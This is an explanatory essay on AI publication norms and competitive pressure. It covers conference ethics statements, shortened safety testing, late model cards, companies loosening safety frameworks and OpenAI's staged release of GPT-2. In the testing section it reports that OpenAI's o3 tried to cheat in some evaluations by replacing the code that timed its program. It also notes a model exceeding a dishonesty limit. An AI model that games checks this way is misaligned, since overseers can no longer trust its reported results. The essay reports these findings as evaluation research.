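*AI Ethics Statements* (Ashurst, Hine and colleagues, 2021) analysed the statements in all 1,898 accepted papers. They averaged 169 words. Around 10% of papers effectively declined to provide one, which the rules allowed for work without foreseeable applications. This share was 25% for theory and 1% for research on the social aspects of machine learning. The shortest statements read "Not applicable", while the longest, in OpenAI's paper on GPT-3, was more than 4,000 words. Words for benefits appeared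 more often than words for harms.

Ashurst and colleagues conclude that some authors thought carefully about their work but had little incentive to do so and some incentive to play down the risks. *Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements* (2021) notes that authors also had little guidance. Neither study shows whether the requirement led anyone to delay or withhold a result. Authors wrote the statements after finishing the research, when it was late to choose a safer project but still early enough to hold back code or weights.

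In 2021, NeurIPS replaced the separate statement with a checklist on which authors state whether they have discussed possible negative effects. In the 2025 version, they also state whether they describe safeguards for releasing models or data with a high risk of misuse. They may answer no if they give a reason. Other conferences have adopted similar measures. *Atomist or Holist* (2022) reports that CVPR, a computer-vision conference, adapted the NeurIPS guidelines in 2022 and "strongly encourages" authors to discuss the consequences of their work.

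Ethics review has more force than a statement, but reviewers often disagree about which papers need it. In 2021, NeurIPS sent a sample of submissions to two committees. One flagged 23 papers for ethics review and the other flagged 22, but only three papers were on both lists, according to *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (2023).

An author whose paper is rejected can also try elsewhere. *Governing AI Research Through Peer Review* (2026) tracked papers that received ethics flags at ICLR and were later resubmitted, and interviewed authors. Authors made concessions while reviewers could still influence the decision, but a rejection ended that influence, and the next reviewers might not notice the problem. Even large revisions to a paper often left the underlying research unchanged. The study could not count projects that authors abandoned because of a flag, so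 it may underestimate the effect of flags. It recommends earlier review and a duty to disclose previous flags when resubmitting.

Computer security and privacy conferences reserve the right to reject a paper if its authors haven't shown that they addressed ethical and legal concerns. *Reflection, Education, Consistency* (2026), an interview study, found that people who had helped run these conferences widely considered this right essential. One former committee chair argued that without rejections, people inclined to act unethically would have no reason to change. Rejection threatens the credit that authors want, but it works better as a penalty for misconduct than as protection against a dangerous result, because the authors may already have posted the result online.

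### Would strict norms drive research underground?

The Montreal AI Ethics Institute considered whether stricter rules could create a "black market" for research. Researchers whose papers were too risky for conferences might circulate them by other means, and the most dangerous work would then receive the least scrutiny from the rest of the field.

In reply, the Montreal AI Ethics Institute points out that most people able to do such research work for universities or companies and need recognised publications under their own names to advance. It adds that appearing in a respected journal or conference draws attention to a paper and makes it look approved, so the same result may do less harm if it stays obscure.

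The strength of this reply depends on why a researcher is hurrying. It is fairly convincing for a young academic who needs conference papers to get a job, but weaker for someone with a secure reputation, or for a criminal or a government that never wanted credit. A popular preprint can also build a reputation without a conference's approval. The ICLR study points to a more ordinary way round the rules, which is to submit the paper elsewhere. The Institute had itself suggested in 2020 that authors should disclose earlier rejections and explain how they had dealt with the reasons for them.

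The Institute also accepts that more thorough review would slow publication, but sees some benefit in this. Researchers would have more time to absorb new work, and the prospect of a long review might discourage them from cutting corners.

### When companies stop publishing

Companies have played a large part in this academic competition. Ashurst and colleagues found that nearly four in ten papers at NeurIPS in 2020 had at least one author from industry, and 13% had one from Google. Publishing helped companies recruit researchers who wanted credit for their work. Companies had more to lose from publishing once the same research supported products that earned a lot of money, because rivals could learn from a paper how to catch up.

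OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 left out the model's size, training data and training method. OpenAI gave both competition and safety as reasons, and outsiders could not tell how much each had mattered. In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported, citing current and former staff, that Google DeepMind had made its internal review of papers stricter and placed a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers on generative AI. Former researchers said the company was most reluctant to publish innovations that competitors could use and results that made its Gemini models look bad.

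A six-month embargo is meant to protect a company's lead, while the similar waiting periods that some people propose are meant for safety. The company will hold back a harmless method that makes training cheaper, but it has no commercial reason to hold back a dangerous finding that its rivals wouldn't want. It can also withhold the paper while selling access to the model, which criminals can then misuse. If it suppresses results that embarrass it, users may never hear about a safety problem. Commercial secrecy also doesn't require anyone to use the delay to warn people at risk or build defences.

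Commercial secrecy can still unintentionally reduce misuse, since a method hidden from rivals is also hidden from criminals. But this protection lasts only as long as the company finds secrecy profitable. Secrecy may also undermine future safety norms, because researchers who have seen employers block papers to protect a product may suspect the same motive when someone asks them to delay publication for safety reasons.

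## Have AI companies cut safety precautions to keep up with rivals?

AI companies have shortened safety tests, published safety reports late and loosened their own rules while competing closely with one another. Whether competition caused this is harder to establish. The clearest evidence that it did is that two companies' safety rules include provisions about their rivals. Much of the evidence about testing comes from unnamed staff.

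### How long a lead lasts

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines results from more than 50 benchmarks into a single capability score for each model. OpenAI's GPT-4 had the highest score for 352 days after its release in March 2023. Another 17 models then took first place up to June 2026, and the median lead was about seven weeks. OpenAI's o1 had the second-longest lead, at 98 days.

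A delay therefore uses up more of a company's lead than it used to. OpenAI tested GPT-4 for six months, according to The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*. At the recent pace, three or four new leaders could appear in that time. Even the six weeks that Amodei called a substantial delay would take up most of a typical lead.

These figures probably exaggerate the pressure, because Epoch AI counts models, not companies. GPT-5's lead ended after 61 days, when OpenAI itself released GPT-5 Pro, which scored less than half a point higher. Epoch AI treats any increase as a change of leader, even when the difference is within the margin of error. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* describes the figures as evidence of much fiercer competition, but also notes that each new leader now improves on the last by less. A company that falls half a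 point behind may lose few customers. But some leads pass quickly to a rival. Google's Gemini 3 Pro took the lead in November 2025, and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro overtook it 23 days later.

### Shorter testing at OpenAI

In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had cut the time for safety testing from months to days (summarised in Chivers, 2025, *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate*). The newspaper cited eight people familiar with the matter, who said testing had become less thorough and had fewer resources (*OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing*, 2025).

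The Decoder gives more detail. Testers had only days to evaluate o3, a more capable model than GPT-4, and the newspaper's sources said that OpenAI wanted to release models faster to keep pace with Meta, Google and xAI. There were also two complaints about the tests themselves:

- **Fine-tuning.** OpenAI had committed itself to specialised tests for misuse, such as help with biological weapons. In these tests, evaluators train a model further on custom data to find out how much a determined user could get from it. OpenAI had reportedly done this only with older, less capable models. Its safety report on o3-mini gave such a result for GPT-4o but none for newer models.
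- **Checkpoints.** Some tests used checkpoints, which are intermediate versions of a model that the company is still developing. A former technical employee called this bad practice, since the public receives a different version.

OpenAI replied that automation had made testing more efficient and that the checkpoints were nearly identical to the final models. Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems, said the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness. OpenAI also pointed out that no standard requires fine-tuning tests, and said it followed best practice and documented its methods openly.

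This reply addresses the complaint about time better than the complaint about fine-tuning. In a day, software can run a set of questions that once took people weeks, so testing can become faster without becoming worse. But automation doesn't explain why OpenAI would fine-tune an old model but not a new one. It is also less useful for finding dangers that nobody has written a test for yet, and Solaiman expects that kind of research to take weeks or months.

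Some testers had longer than a few days. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, spent three weeks testing o3 before its release, according to The Decoder. It found that the model tried to cheat in about 1–2% of test cases. In one, o3 replaced the code that timed its program so that the program appeared faster than it was. OpenAI says that it has also given outside testers early checkpoints and versions with fewer safeguards, which let them test for abilities that safeguards might hide. Early access gives testers more time, but the same objection about unfinished versions applies.

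Leaks are also selective, because an employee who thinks the tests were too short has more reason to call a journalist than one who thinks they were adequate. But Jan Leike, OpenAI's former head of alignment, had already made a similar complaint when he left in 2024 after disagreeing with its leaders over safety. Windows Central's *OpenAI is reportedly prioritizing shiny products over safety processes (again)* cites his charge that safety had taken a back seat to products. Together, these accounts are fairly good evidence that OpenAI gave some testers much less time than before. The evidence that it missed dangers as a result is weaker, and the link to competition depends on unnamed people's claims about the company's motives.

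### Late and missing safety reports

Safety reports provide a public record that doesn't depend on leaks. Developers usually publish a model card or system card with a new model, describing how they tested it, what it can do and what risks they found. Anyone can compare the card's date with the model's launch date.

Google launched Gemini 2.5 Pro in late March 2025, claiming that it led common benchmarks "by meaningful margins", but published no model card. Nolan and Kahn (2025), in *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report*, describe three sets of promises that this appeared to break. Google had agreed at the White House in July 2023 to publish reports on all major public releases more powerful than the existing state of the art. It accepted a G7 code of conduct that October, and made similar commitments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024.

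Google DeepMind said on 2 April that it had tested Gemini 2.5 Pro before release and that a report was "forthcoming". About three weeks after the launch, it published a six-page report, which one AI governance expert called "meager" and "worrisome" (Kahn and Nolan, 2025, *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro*). A longer report appeared in late June.

The dispute continued into the summer, when 60 British lawmakers signed an open letter accusing Google DeepMind of a breach of trust. Nolan (2025), in *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'*, reports that the company said it was keeping its commitments and that the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, had been among the testers. The two sides disagreed partly over what counts as a release. Google had called the March version a "preview", although the public could use it, and the lawmakers asked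 the company to count a model as deployed from the day it becomes publicly accessible.

Elon Musk's company xAI released Grok 4 on 9 July 2025, also without a model card. Eight days later, Nolan (2025) reported in *Elon Musk released xAI's Grok 4 without any safety reports* that xAI said it had carried out internal evaluations. xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) is dated 20 August, six weeks after the launch, and covers abuse, worrying tendencies in the model's behaviour, and dual-use capabilities.

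OpenAI announced in April 2025 that it would not publish a safety report for GPT-4.1 because it was "not a frontier model". Epoch AI's scores support that description, since GPT-4.1 scored 137.5 and OpenAI's o3, released two days later, scored 147.1.

| Model | Launch | First safety report | Company's explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Late March 2025 | About three weeks later | Tests took place before launch; report to follow |
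| GPT-4.1 | 14 April 2025 | None planned | Not a frontier model |
| Grok 4 | 9 July 2025 | About six weeks later | Internal evaluations took place |

A company that publishes its report late may still have finished its tests before launching the model. But outsiders can't tell whether the company was slow to write up its results or was still testing, and they can't check its judgement until many people are already using the model.

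Several observers blamed competition. Sandra Wachter of the Oxford Internet Institute told Nolan and Kahn that the pressure to be first and dominant had grown, and that safety standards were falling across the industry. Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, an American advocacy group, said companies unable to keep their own basic promises were clearly releasing models too quickly. Both were inferring the companies' motives from outside.

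Competition can't be the whole explanation, because companies facing the same competition behaved differently. Transformer's *Google breaks its promises* contrasted Google's launch with those of Anthropic, OpenAI and even Meta, which had published model cards with their models. But OpenAI published the card for its Deep Research tool weeks after launch, and critics found Meta's report on Llama 4 too short.

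Google seems to have reported more promptly since then. Google DeepMind's *Model cards* lists the latest update to the Gemini 3 Pro card as 18 November 2025, the day the model launched. The cards for Gemini 3.1 Pro, released in February 2026, and Gemini 3.5 Flash, released in May, were also last updated on launch day. If those dates are accurate, each card was available by launch day.

xAI now says in *Trust & Safety* that it publishes detailed cards for all its frontier models. Its *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026) describes a test in which Grok received several thousand harmful requests in six languages and a second model judged whether Grok refused them. The test is reused from the Grok 4 card, which makes the two models easier to compare, but it may miss newer kinds of misuse.

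### Rules that depend on rivals

A safety framework is a company's published policy that ties levels of model capability to required precautions. OpenAI updated its version, the Preparedness Framework, in April 2025. Goldman and Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, reported that the company no longer treated mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk. The new version also allows OpenAI to adjust its own requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

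OpenAI said it would make such an adjustment only after confirming that the risks had really changed, announcing the adjustment publicly and checking that it didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also said it would keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's.

There is a reasonable argument for such a clause. If a dangerous capability is already freely available, one company's safeguards may prevent little additional harm, and a rule that a company would abandon under pressure offers little protection anyway. The weakness is that OpenAI decides for itself whether the conditions apply. If every developer adopted a similar clause, one careless release could lead companies to cut their safeguards in turn, even if each stayed slightly more careful than the last one to do so.

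Anthropic made a larger change in February 2026, when it removed a pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. The pledge had been part of its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. Under the new policy, Anthropic would not pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. Anthropic said that if careful developers stopped while others continued, those with the weakest protections would set the pace and the world could become less safe. The new policy relies more on published safety plans and risk reports.

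In terms of the two-company game, Anthropic first promised to wait regardless of what its rival did, then replaced this with a promise to wait only when it was well ahead. Leads are usually short, going by Epoch AI's figures, so this condition would probably seldom be met. Anthropic's argument may still be right, because customers might move to a less careful developer. But any other developer could use the same argument, and if all of them did, nobody would pause.

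In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) accepts that commercial incentives can spur a race to the bottom. He says Anthropic has tried to create a "race to the top" by showing that careful development can succeed commercially and making safety something companies compete on. He also argues that coordination would let developers take more time without losing commercial advantage, which implies that a developer who waited alone would lose some. His testimony is useful because he makes such decisions, but he also benefits if the rules he proposes slow his rivals.

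These two policies are the strongest evidence that competition affects precautions, because the companies put the connection in writing. The policies show what the companies allow themselves to do, which may differ from what they do. Anthropic's November 2026 release pause, for instance, came nine months after it dropped the pledge.

A company can also exceed its own limits without mentioning competitors. In 2025, xAI published a framework that limited a model's rate of dishonest answers on a test called MASK to 50%. According to *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, a critical essay, the company announced a week later that it had released Grok Code Fast 1, which had a rate of 71.9%. xAI said the model was meant for programming, was unlikely to be widely used as a general assistant and had weaker dual-use capabilities than Grok 4. That may be a good reason to apply a different limit to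 programming tools, but the company gave it only after the model had exceeded the existing one.

### Did precautions fall across the industry?

Individual cases could mislead, since a prompt safety report seldom makes the news. Independent grades are one way to check. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, asks a panel of experts to grade companies for its AI Safety Index. Between July and December 2025, OpenAI's overall grade rose from C to C+ and Google DeepMind's from C− to C. Anthropic stayed at C+, while xAI and Meta stayed at D.

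These grades suggest that the companies differed a good deal and that the better ones improved slightly, rather than that there was a general collapse. But the index covers governance and disclosure as well as precautions, so a company can improve its grade by publishing more about what it already does. Half a year is also a short period. The institute has long argued for slower AI development, which may influence the questions it asks.

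Other assessments measure only disclosure. The *OpenAI Transparency Report*, from Stanford University's research centre CRFM, scores the company item by item. It gave OpenAI 0 for explaining how it acquired its training data, because the system card for o3 and o4-mini named only broad categories such as public internet data. A low score on disclosure reveals little about how well OpenAI tested those models.

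Companies' practices appear to have diverged in 2025. Some companies reported on time while others were late, and the same company could be careful with one model and less careful with the next. By 2026, Google and xAI were publishing model cards more regularly. There is much less evidence about the precautions behind those documents, such as how long testers had, which version they tested and whether anyone postponed a launch because of the results.

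### What experts expect from competition

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 272 experts from 37 countries about 24 kinds of AI risk. It used the Delphi method, in which participants answer anonymously, read one another's answers and reasons, and may then revise their own. The three rounds ran from September to November 2025.

One of the risks was "competitive dynamics", which the study defined as developers or states racing to build and deploy AI for strategic or economic advantage, increasing the risk that they release unsafe systems. The experts gave it an average severity of 3.49 out of 5, tied for highest with dangerous AI capabilities and with weapons and cyberattacks. On average, they estimated a 16.6% chance that competition would cause catastrophic harm by 2030 if organisations and governments took no further measures.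 Catastrophic harm meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or comparable damage to things like democracy.

The experts also seem to think this risk can be reduced. When the researchers asked them to assume practical, cost-effective measures, their estimate for competition fell to 7%. The estimates for dangerous capabilities and for weapons and cyberattacks started at about 21% and fell only to 12%. Saeri and colleagues caution that higher estimates have more room to fall, but the estimate for competition started lower than the other two and still fell by about as many percentage points. The experts may therefore see competition as easier to manage, although the study didn't specify the measures and each expert may have imagined different ones.

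Readers have good reasons to treat the percentages cautiously. Experts rated only the risks they said they knew about, and people who specialise in a danger may be unusually worried by it. When all the experts chose their three greatest concerns from the full list, competition was not among the five most common answers. Saeri and colleagues note that subject experts often give higher probabilities to extreme outcomes than skilled forecasters do.

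The study also can't show that companies have cut precautions, because its questions were about future harm and its definition already included the assumption that racing leads to unsafe releases. Many of the experts evidently find the mechanism in the formal models plausible, though, since they named race pressures and first-mover advantages in their written comments as factors behind the most severe risks.

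### Would companies have been more careful without rivals?

To measure the effect of competition, researchers would need to know what precautions the same companies would have taken without it. In their study of structural biology, Hill and Stein used publicly funded groups for comparison. AI has no obvious equivalent, since every company with a frontier model has rivals.

OpenAI tested GPT-4 for six months, when no other company had a model as capable. Two years later, with several competitors close behind, it reportedly gave some testers only days with o3. This fits the theory that competition weakens safety precautions, but much else had changed that could also have shortened testing. Evaluators of o3 could reuse many methods that GPT-4's evaluators had to invent. OpenAI was also releasing models more often, so each one differed less from the last.

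Nolan and Kahn point out that the Trump administration had rescinded a Biden-era executive order on AI and signalled lighter regulation. At a summit in Paris in early 2025, Vice President JD Vance said that policies for growth should come before safety. A company that expected less government scrutiny might have cut back its reports even if its rivals had been far behind.

The question would be easier to answer if companies published, for every release, the date testers received the final version, the launch date and any tests that were skipped. Researchers could then see whether testing gets shorter when a rival has just released a stronger model, and whether models with shorter tests turn out to have more faults after release.

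## What happened when OpenAI held back GPT-2?

On 14 February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2 and said it would not release the full version. OpenAI was then a research laboratory that had begun as a non-profit. AI researchers generally expected one another to share code and models along with their papers, and the announcement started a long argument about whether researchers should ever withhold a model for fear of misuse.

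GPT-2 was trained only to predict the next word of a text. It learned from 8 million web pages and had 1.5 billion parameters, more than ten times as many as its predecessor. Given two sentences about English-speaking unicorns in the Andes, it wrote a coherent news story in which a biologist called Jorge Pérez, from the University of La Paz, explained the discovery. Getting a good result usually took a few attempts, though on familiar topics such as Brexit about half the samples were reasonable.

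### Why OpenAI waited

OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) lists misleading news articles, impersonation, fake or abusive social media posts, and spam and phishing as possible misuses of GPT-2. OpenAI withheld the full model's weights, the training data and the training code, but published a technical paper, a much smaller model and the code for generating text with it. It called this "an experiment in responsible disclosure", borrowing a term from computer security, and admitted that it was not sure the decision was right. OpenAI knew that other groups could reproduce the model, but hoped that fewer would do so at first and that researchers would use the time to discuss the consequences.

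*The Artefacts of Intelligence*, Shevlane's doctoral thesis, gives the fullest account of the decision. It is based on 42 interviews with AI researchers, some of them at OpenAI. A senior employee told Shevlane that staff had spent months playing with the model and wondering whether they had built "deep fakes for text". Some people urged OpenAI not to release it before the American midterm elections of November 2018. The worry grew as the model improved with further training. Around the turn of the year, the same employee used it to generate false stories about Theresa May and sent them to colleagues, who were alarmed by how good they were.

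The decision was also partly symbolic. The employee expected much more capable models within a few years and thought researchers would not be ready to withhold them unless they had practised withholding less dangerous ones.

Competition from Google influenced when OpenAI announced GPT-2, giving it a reason to publicise the model quickly even while it held back the weights. In January 2019, Google researchers published a post about a related design and mentioned "generating realistic, long articles" as an exciting use for it. OpenAI's staff concluded that Google would soon release such models in the usual way. Staged release could work only if OpenAI announced its model first, because withholding a model is pointless once people can download a similar one.

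### Four stages in nine months

The February announcement left open whether OpenAI would ever release the full model. In May, OpenAI described its plan as a staged release, which would give people time to study each version before the next one came out.

| 2019 | Size of model released | What OpenAI shared with it |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million parameters | Technical paper, code for generating text |
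| May | 355 million | Sample texts from all four sizes, a simple detector |
| August | 774 million | First version of a report on social impacts, a template agreement for sharing models |
| November | 1.5 billion | Updated report, a stronger detector |

Older articles give the two smallest sizes as 117 million and 345 million, because OpenAI had miscounted the parameters.

While the larger versions of GPT-2 were still private, OpenAI shared them with four research groups. Cornell University studied whether people believed the model's text, and the Middlebury Institute's centre on terrorism studied how extremists could use the model. The University of Oregon worked on bias, and the University of Texas at Austin studied whether software could still detect the model's text after further training.

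*Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019), OpenAI's own account of the release, summarises its contract with partners. Partners could use the model only for approved research and could not pass it on. They had to report every four weeks and show OpenAI any paper 30 days before submitting it. OpenAI could refuse permission to publish only on safety grounds. The partner's liability was unlimited, while OpenAI's was very limited. Each agreement took a long time to negotiate, and Solaiman and colleagues suggested that in future an organisation might vet researchers once and then give them access to several models.

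### What OpenAI learned while it waited

OpenAI looked for misuse by watching public websites and forums where people had previously organised disinformation or harassment. It found people discussing how to misuse GPT-2, but no sign that they were misusing it. Those people seemed to know little about machine learning, and by mid-May they were discussing misuse less. Solaiman and colleagues believed that press coverage of the February announcement, which warned of misuse, had prompted the discussion.

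This method could reveal only what people said in public. Solaiman and colleagues divided possible attackers into unskilled people, people who could program a tool such as a spam generator, and well-funded groups such as those working for states. They could observe the first two fairly well but the third hardly at all. They also knew that several governments had experimented with GPT-2.

The Middlebury researchers tested what a determined group could do with GPT-2 by training it further on white supremacist, Marxist, jihadist and anarchist writing. Each version then produced propaganda consistent with its ideology. This showed that the misuse was possible, but it didn't show that anyone had tried it.

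Sarah Kreps and Miles McCain at Cornell showed people news stories written by GPT-2. OpenAI reported in August that 72% of one group judged the stories credible, compared with 83% for real *New York Times* articles. A person had picked out the better samples, as a propagandist might. Kreps and McCain then repeated the test without this selection and scored credibility out of 10. The 355-million-parameter version scored 6.07, the 774-million-parameter version 6.72 and the full model 6.91. Many readers noticed mistakes in the stories but explained them away because the story as a whole seemed plausible.

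OpenAI cited the small difference between the last two scores as a reason for releasing the full model in November. Staged release is supposed to work this way, with evidence from one version informing the decision about the next. But OpenAI was comparing the full model with a version it had already released three months earlier. If each version differs only slightly from the last, a developer can justify every release and still end up far from where it started.

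GPT-2's text was hard to detect. OpenAI's first simple detector could tell the smallest model's text from human writing 88% of the time, but only 74% of the time for the full model, when guessing would give 50%. Restricting the model to its more likely words made its text much easier to detect. By November, OpenAI had a detector that was right about 95% of the time, which it still considered too low to rely on alone. Suppose a website had a million posts, of which 10,000 were machine-written, and a detector was right 95% of the time about both human and machine text. It would detect 9,500 of the machine-written posts but also flag 49,500 human ones, so people would have written about five in six of the flagged posts. OpenAI thought a working system might need to be right at least 99.9% of the time.

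OpenAI published the detector anyway, although people who wanted to evade it could now practise against it.

### Two attempts to copy the model

On 6 June 2019, Connor Leahy, a student at the Technical University of Munich, published an essay announcing that he had replicated the full GPT-2 and would release it on 1 July. He had spent about 200 hours and several hundred euros of his own on the project, and Google had provided the computing power free through a program for researchers. He thought OpenAI was wrong to withhold the model, but he invited readers to change his mind.

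Three OpenAI researchers talked to him for an hour. He found them open and respectful, and learned more about their reasons, but still meant to go ahead. He then spoke to Buck Shlegeris of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studies the risks of advanced AI. Shlegeris argued that establishing a norm of caution mattered more than how dangerous GPT-2 was, because someone would eventually build a model that really was dangerous, and researchers would need to have accepted the norm before then. No such norm could form, he said, if people overrode one another's safety concerns whenever they disagreed with them.

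This persuaded Leahy, who announced on 13 June that he would keep the model private, although he still held most of his original views about GPT-2 itself. He wrote that careers and market share could depend on being first, and that researchers should be able to delay a release to evaluate a model further without being ridiculed or punished, even if their fears later proved unfounded.

Leahy gave up less by withholding his model than he had first thought. In *Addendum*, published the same day, he acknowledged that his copy was much weaker than the original. On the LAMBADA test, where lower scores are better, GPT-2 scored 8.63 and his model 109.47. He doubted that his model was even as dangerous as the smallest version of GPT-2, which anyone could already download. He still thought someone might use it as a shortcut to a better model, and that releasing it would undermine his argument. His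 decision is good evidence that a respectful conversation can change a researcher's mind, but weaker evidence that someone with a fully working copy, a rival and a deadline would have made the same choice.

Two master's students at Brown University, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, did release a copy of the full-sized model in August. Their paper with colleagues, *OpenGPT-2*, reported scores similar to GPT-2's on most tests. The students, who had never worked on language models before, adapted the code of GROVER, a similar model from the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI, and rebuilt the training data by collecting web pages that Reddit users had recommended. The computing would have cost about $50,000 at commercial prices, but Google provided it free, as it had for Leahy.

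Their main reason was that OpenAI's strategy depended on GPT-2 being hard to copy. If two beginners could copy it, so could many other people, and withholding the weights protected nobody. They also argued that defenders needed access to large language models because these were the best tools for detecting text from other language models. OpenAI's results only partly supported this second argument, since its best detector used a smaller, different kind of model that could not write articles.

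Gokaslan and colleagues had tried several times to reach the GPT-2 researchers with technical questions but failed. OpenAI complained that it could rarely find out how far other groups had got with their copies. By August it had spoken to more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, but it found these conversations awkward because they concerned unpublished work and it often didn't know whom to ask. It later recommended that laboratories set up better channels for such discussions.

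### What the critics said

In *Artificial Intelligence Research Needs Responsible Publication Norms*, Crootof (2019) reports that some commentators accused OpenAI of exaggerating the danger to get attention, while others suggested that it rename itself "ClosedAI". Shevlane suggests that the accusation of publicity seeking came so readily because a laboratory that calls its model dangerous for doing something new is also claiming credit for the new capability. University researchers already felt that company laboratories were better at marketing and received too many of the citations, so they took the warning as self-promotion.

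OpenAI's motives were probably mixed. The announcement ended by inviting readers to apply for jobs, and staff told Shevlane that they wanted to influence how people talked about the technology. But the senior employee also said they had known the reaction would be unpleasant, which suggests they expected to lose some goodwill over the decision.

Critics also doubted that GPT-2 was new enough to pose a new danger. One researcher joked on Twitter that it had become dangerous by beating the previous record by 0.8 on a test of predicting words in Wikipedia articles. On LAMBADA, however, which tests whether a model can follow a long passage, GPT-2 improved the best score from 99 to 8.6 (lower is better). The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model* defended OpenAI but conceded that the method was much like existing ones and that much of the improvement came from more data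 and computing power. *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI*, a fast.ai essay published the day after the announcement, likewise identified scale as the real issue and pointed out that even OpenAI did not claim to be confident about the danger.

These criticisms are compatible with GPT-2 being a real advance. Most AI progress comes in small steps across many papers, so it is rarely obvious when a series of harmless improvements becomes a risk. Shevlane adds that the search for something new narrowed the debate. People discussed fake news because GPT-2 was clearly better at writing than earlier models. They said less about automated surveillance of people's messages, for which public models were already about as useful as GPT-2.

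The complaint about reproducibility is stronger. Without the full model, outsiders could not check OpenAI's results or look for risks it had missed, and many researchers thought they were well placed to do both. OpenAI responded by publishing the smaller models and large collections of the full model's output, and by working with its four partners. This was enough to study detection, but most researchers still depended on OpenAI's choice of partners.

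No one outside OpenAI had authority over the decision. OpenAI assessed the danger, chose who could examine the model, reviewed their papers and set the release dates. Crootof, a law professor, warned that a developer could use safety as a pretext for keeping a commercially valuable model to itself. She proposed that developers disclose what a system can do and why they are withholding it, so that others can challenge weak reasons. OpenAI did much of this. It published its evidence, named its partners and invited criticism. Its contract with the partners did not let it block a paper merely for being embarrassing.

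*On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) went further and proposed a neutral board to choose who received early access. Researchers would then have less reason to fear losing their access if they published something unflattering. The developer would still decide when to release the model.

### From staged weights to a controlled interface

Other developers followed OpenAI's example within months. The GROVER team held back its largest models at first and gave other researchers early access. Hugging Face, a company that distributes AI models, limited the release of a chatbot. AI21 Labs, a start-up, released only a version of its text generator no larger than the public GPT-2. OpenAI also began working with the Partnership on AI on publication norms.

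But staged release of weights depended on the restraint of people who owed OpenAI nothing. Shevlane describes AI research as a field with no central authority, in which most of the knowledge needed to build a given system is already public and the people able to build it are scattered across universities and companies. GPT-2 was also cheap enough for many of them to copy. Even if nobody copied it, OpenAI could not take back a smaller model if its release revealed a problem.

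In 2020, OpenAI offered GPT-3, a model more than a hundred times the size of GPT-2, through an API and kept the weights private. Requests passed through its own servers, so it no longer had to search forums for hints of misuse. The model's size also made it far more expensive to copy. Shevlane studied staged release, the API and ethics rules at conferences. He considers the API the greatest departure from academic publishing and the arrangement that gave the laboratory the most responsibility for its model's effects. The API also let OpenAI charge for access. Because the safest arrangement was now also the profitable one, it was harder to rule out the pretext Crootof had described.

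Several practices from 2019 survived this change. Developers still give outside testers early access, publish model cards and widen access in stages, although the stages now usually differ in who can use a model rather than in the model's size. Releasing weights in stages still had supporters when Solaiman reviewed the options in 2023, but the Stable Diffusion leak had already shown how easily such a schedule could fail.

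Leahy had helped to defend a norm of caution, but he went on to work with EleutherAI, a volunteer group that built and published large language models, including GPT-Neo and GPT-J, as *Connor Leahy on EleutherAI, Replicating GPT-2/GPT-3, AI Risk and Alignment* recounts. This need not contradict his earlier position, because he had argued for taking safety concerns seriously, not for withholding every model. But EleutherAI's releases meant that a developer could not count on the norm to keep a large model out of public hands for long.

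### Did the delay prevent any harm?

When OpenAI released the full model in November, it reported no strong evidence of misuse. The model may never have been very dangerous, the delay may have given people time to prepare, or capable groups may have misused the model without OpenAI noticing. The evidence from 2019 can't distinguish between these explanations, because nobody released an equally capable model without warning in February for comparison.

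The Brown students' release comes closest to a test of whether the delay prevented misuse. From August, anyone could download a model of about the same ability as the one OpenAI was withholding, and OpenAI still saw no misuse in the following three months. This suggests that the last part of the delay prevented little misuse, at least of the kinds OpenAI could observe. OpenAI acknowledged in November that larger models were already public, but said it had kept to its schedule to give the field a complete example of a staged release.

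In August, OpenAI warned that a partner's findings or malicious use could change its plans, but it did not say what result would stop the release. It released the model despite Middlebury's finding that extremists could adapt it, and treated the small rise in the credibility of the model's text as a point in favour. Without a stated threshold, outsiders can't tell whether the evaluation could have led to a different decision.

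Looking back on the release in 2024, Jack Clark, who worked on it and later moved to Anthropic, drew a comparison with financial markets, where investors can be right about what will happen but wrong about when. Willison (2024), who quotes him in *GPT-2 five years later*, noted that by then anyone could train a model of GPT-2's class from scratch for about $20.

The easiest benefits to document are the research on detection and credibility, the template contract and the public argument about norms, though some of this work might have happened anyway. OpenAI also showed that a laboratory could hold a model back for nine months and keep to its plan after others had released similar ones. But OpenAI was not selling GPT-2, so it lost no revenue by waiting, and it had already received credit for the result by publishing the paper in February. The same delay would be much more expensive for a company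 whose income depends on its next model.

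## How did physicists and biologists postpone dangerous publications?

OpenAI had few precedents in its own field when it held back GPT-2, but physicists and biologists had faced similar decisions for decades. In the following three cases, scientists began holding back work without a law requiring them to. American physicists kept discoveries about nuclear fission out of their journals during the Second World War. Molecular biologists stopped some genetic experiments in 1974, and influenza researchers paused work on altered bird flu viruses in 2012.

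### Szilard's appeal and Joliot's refusal

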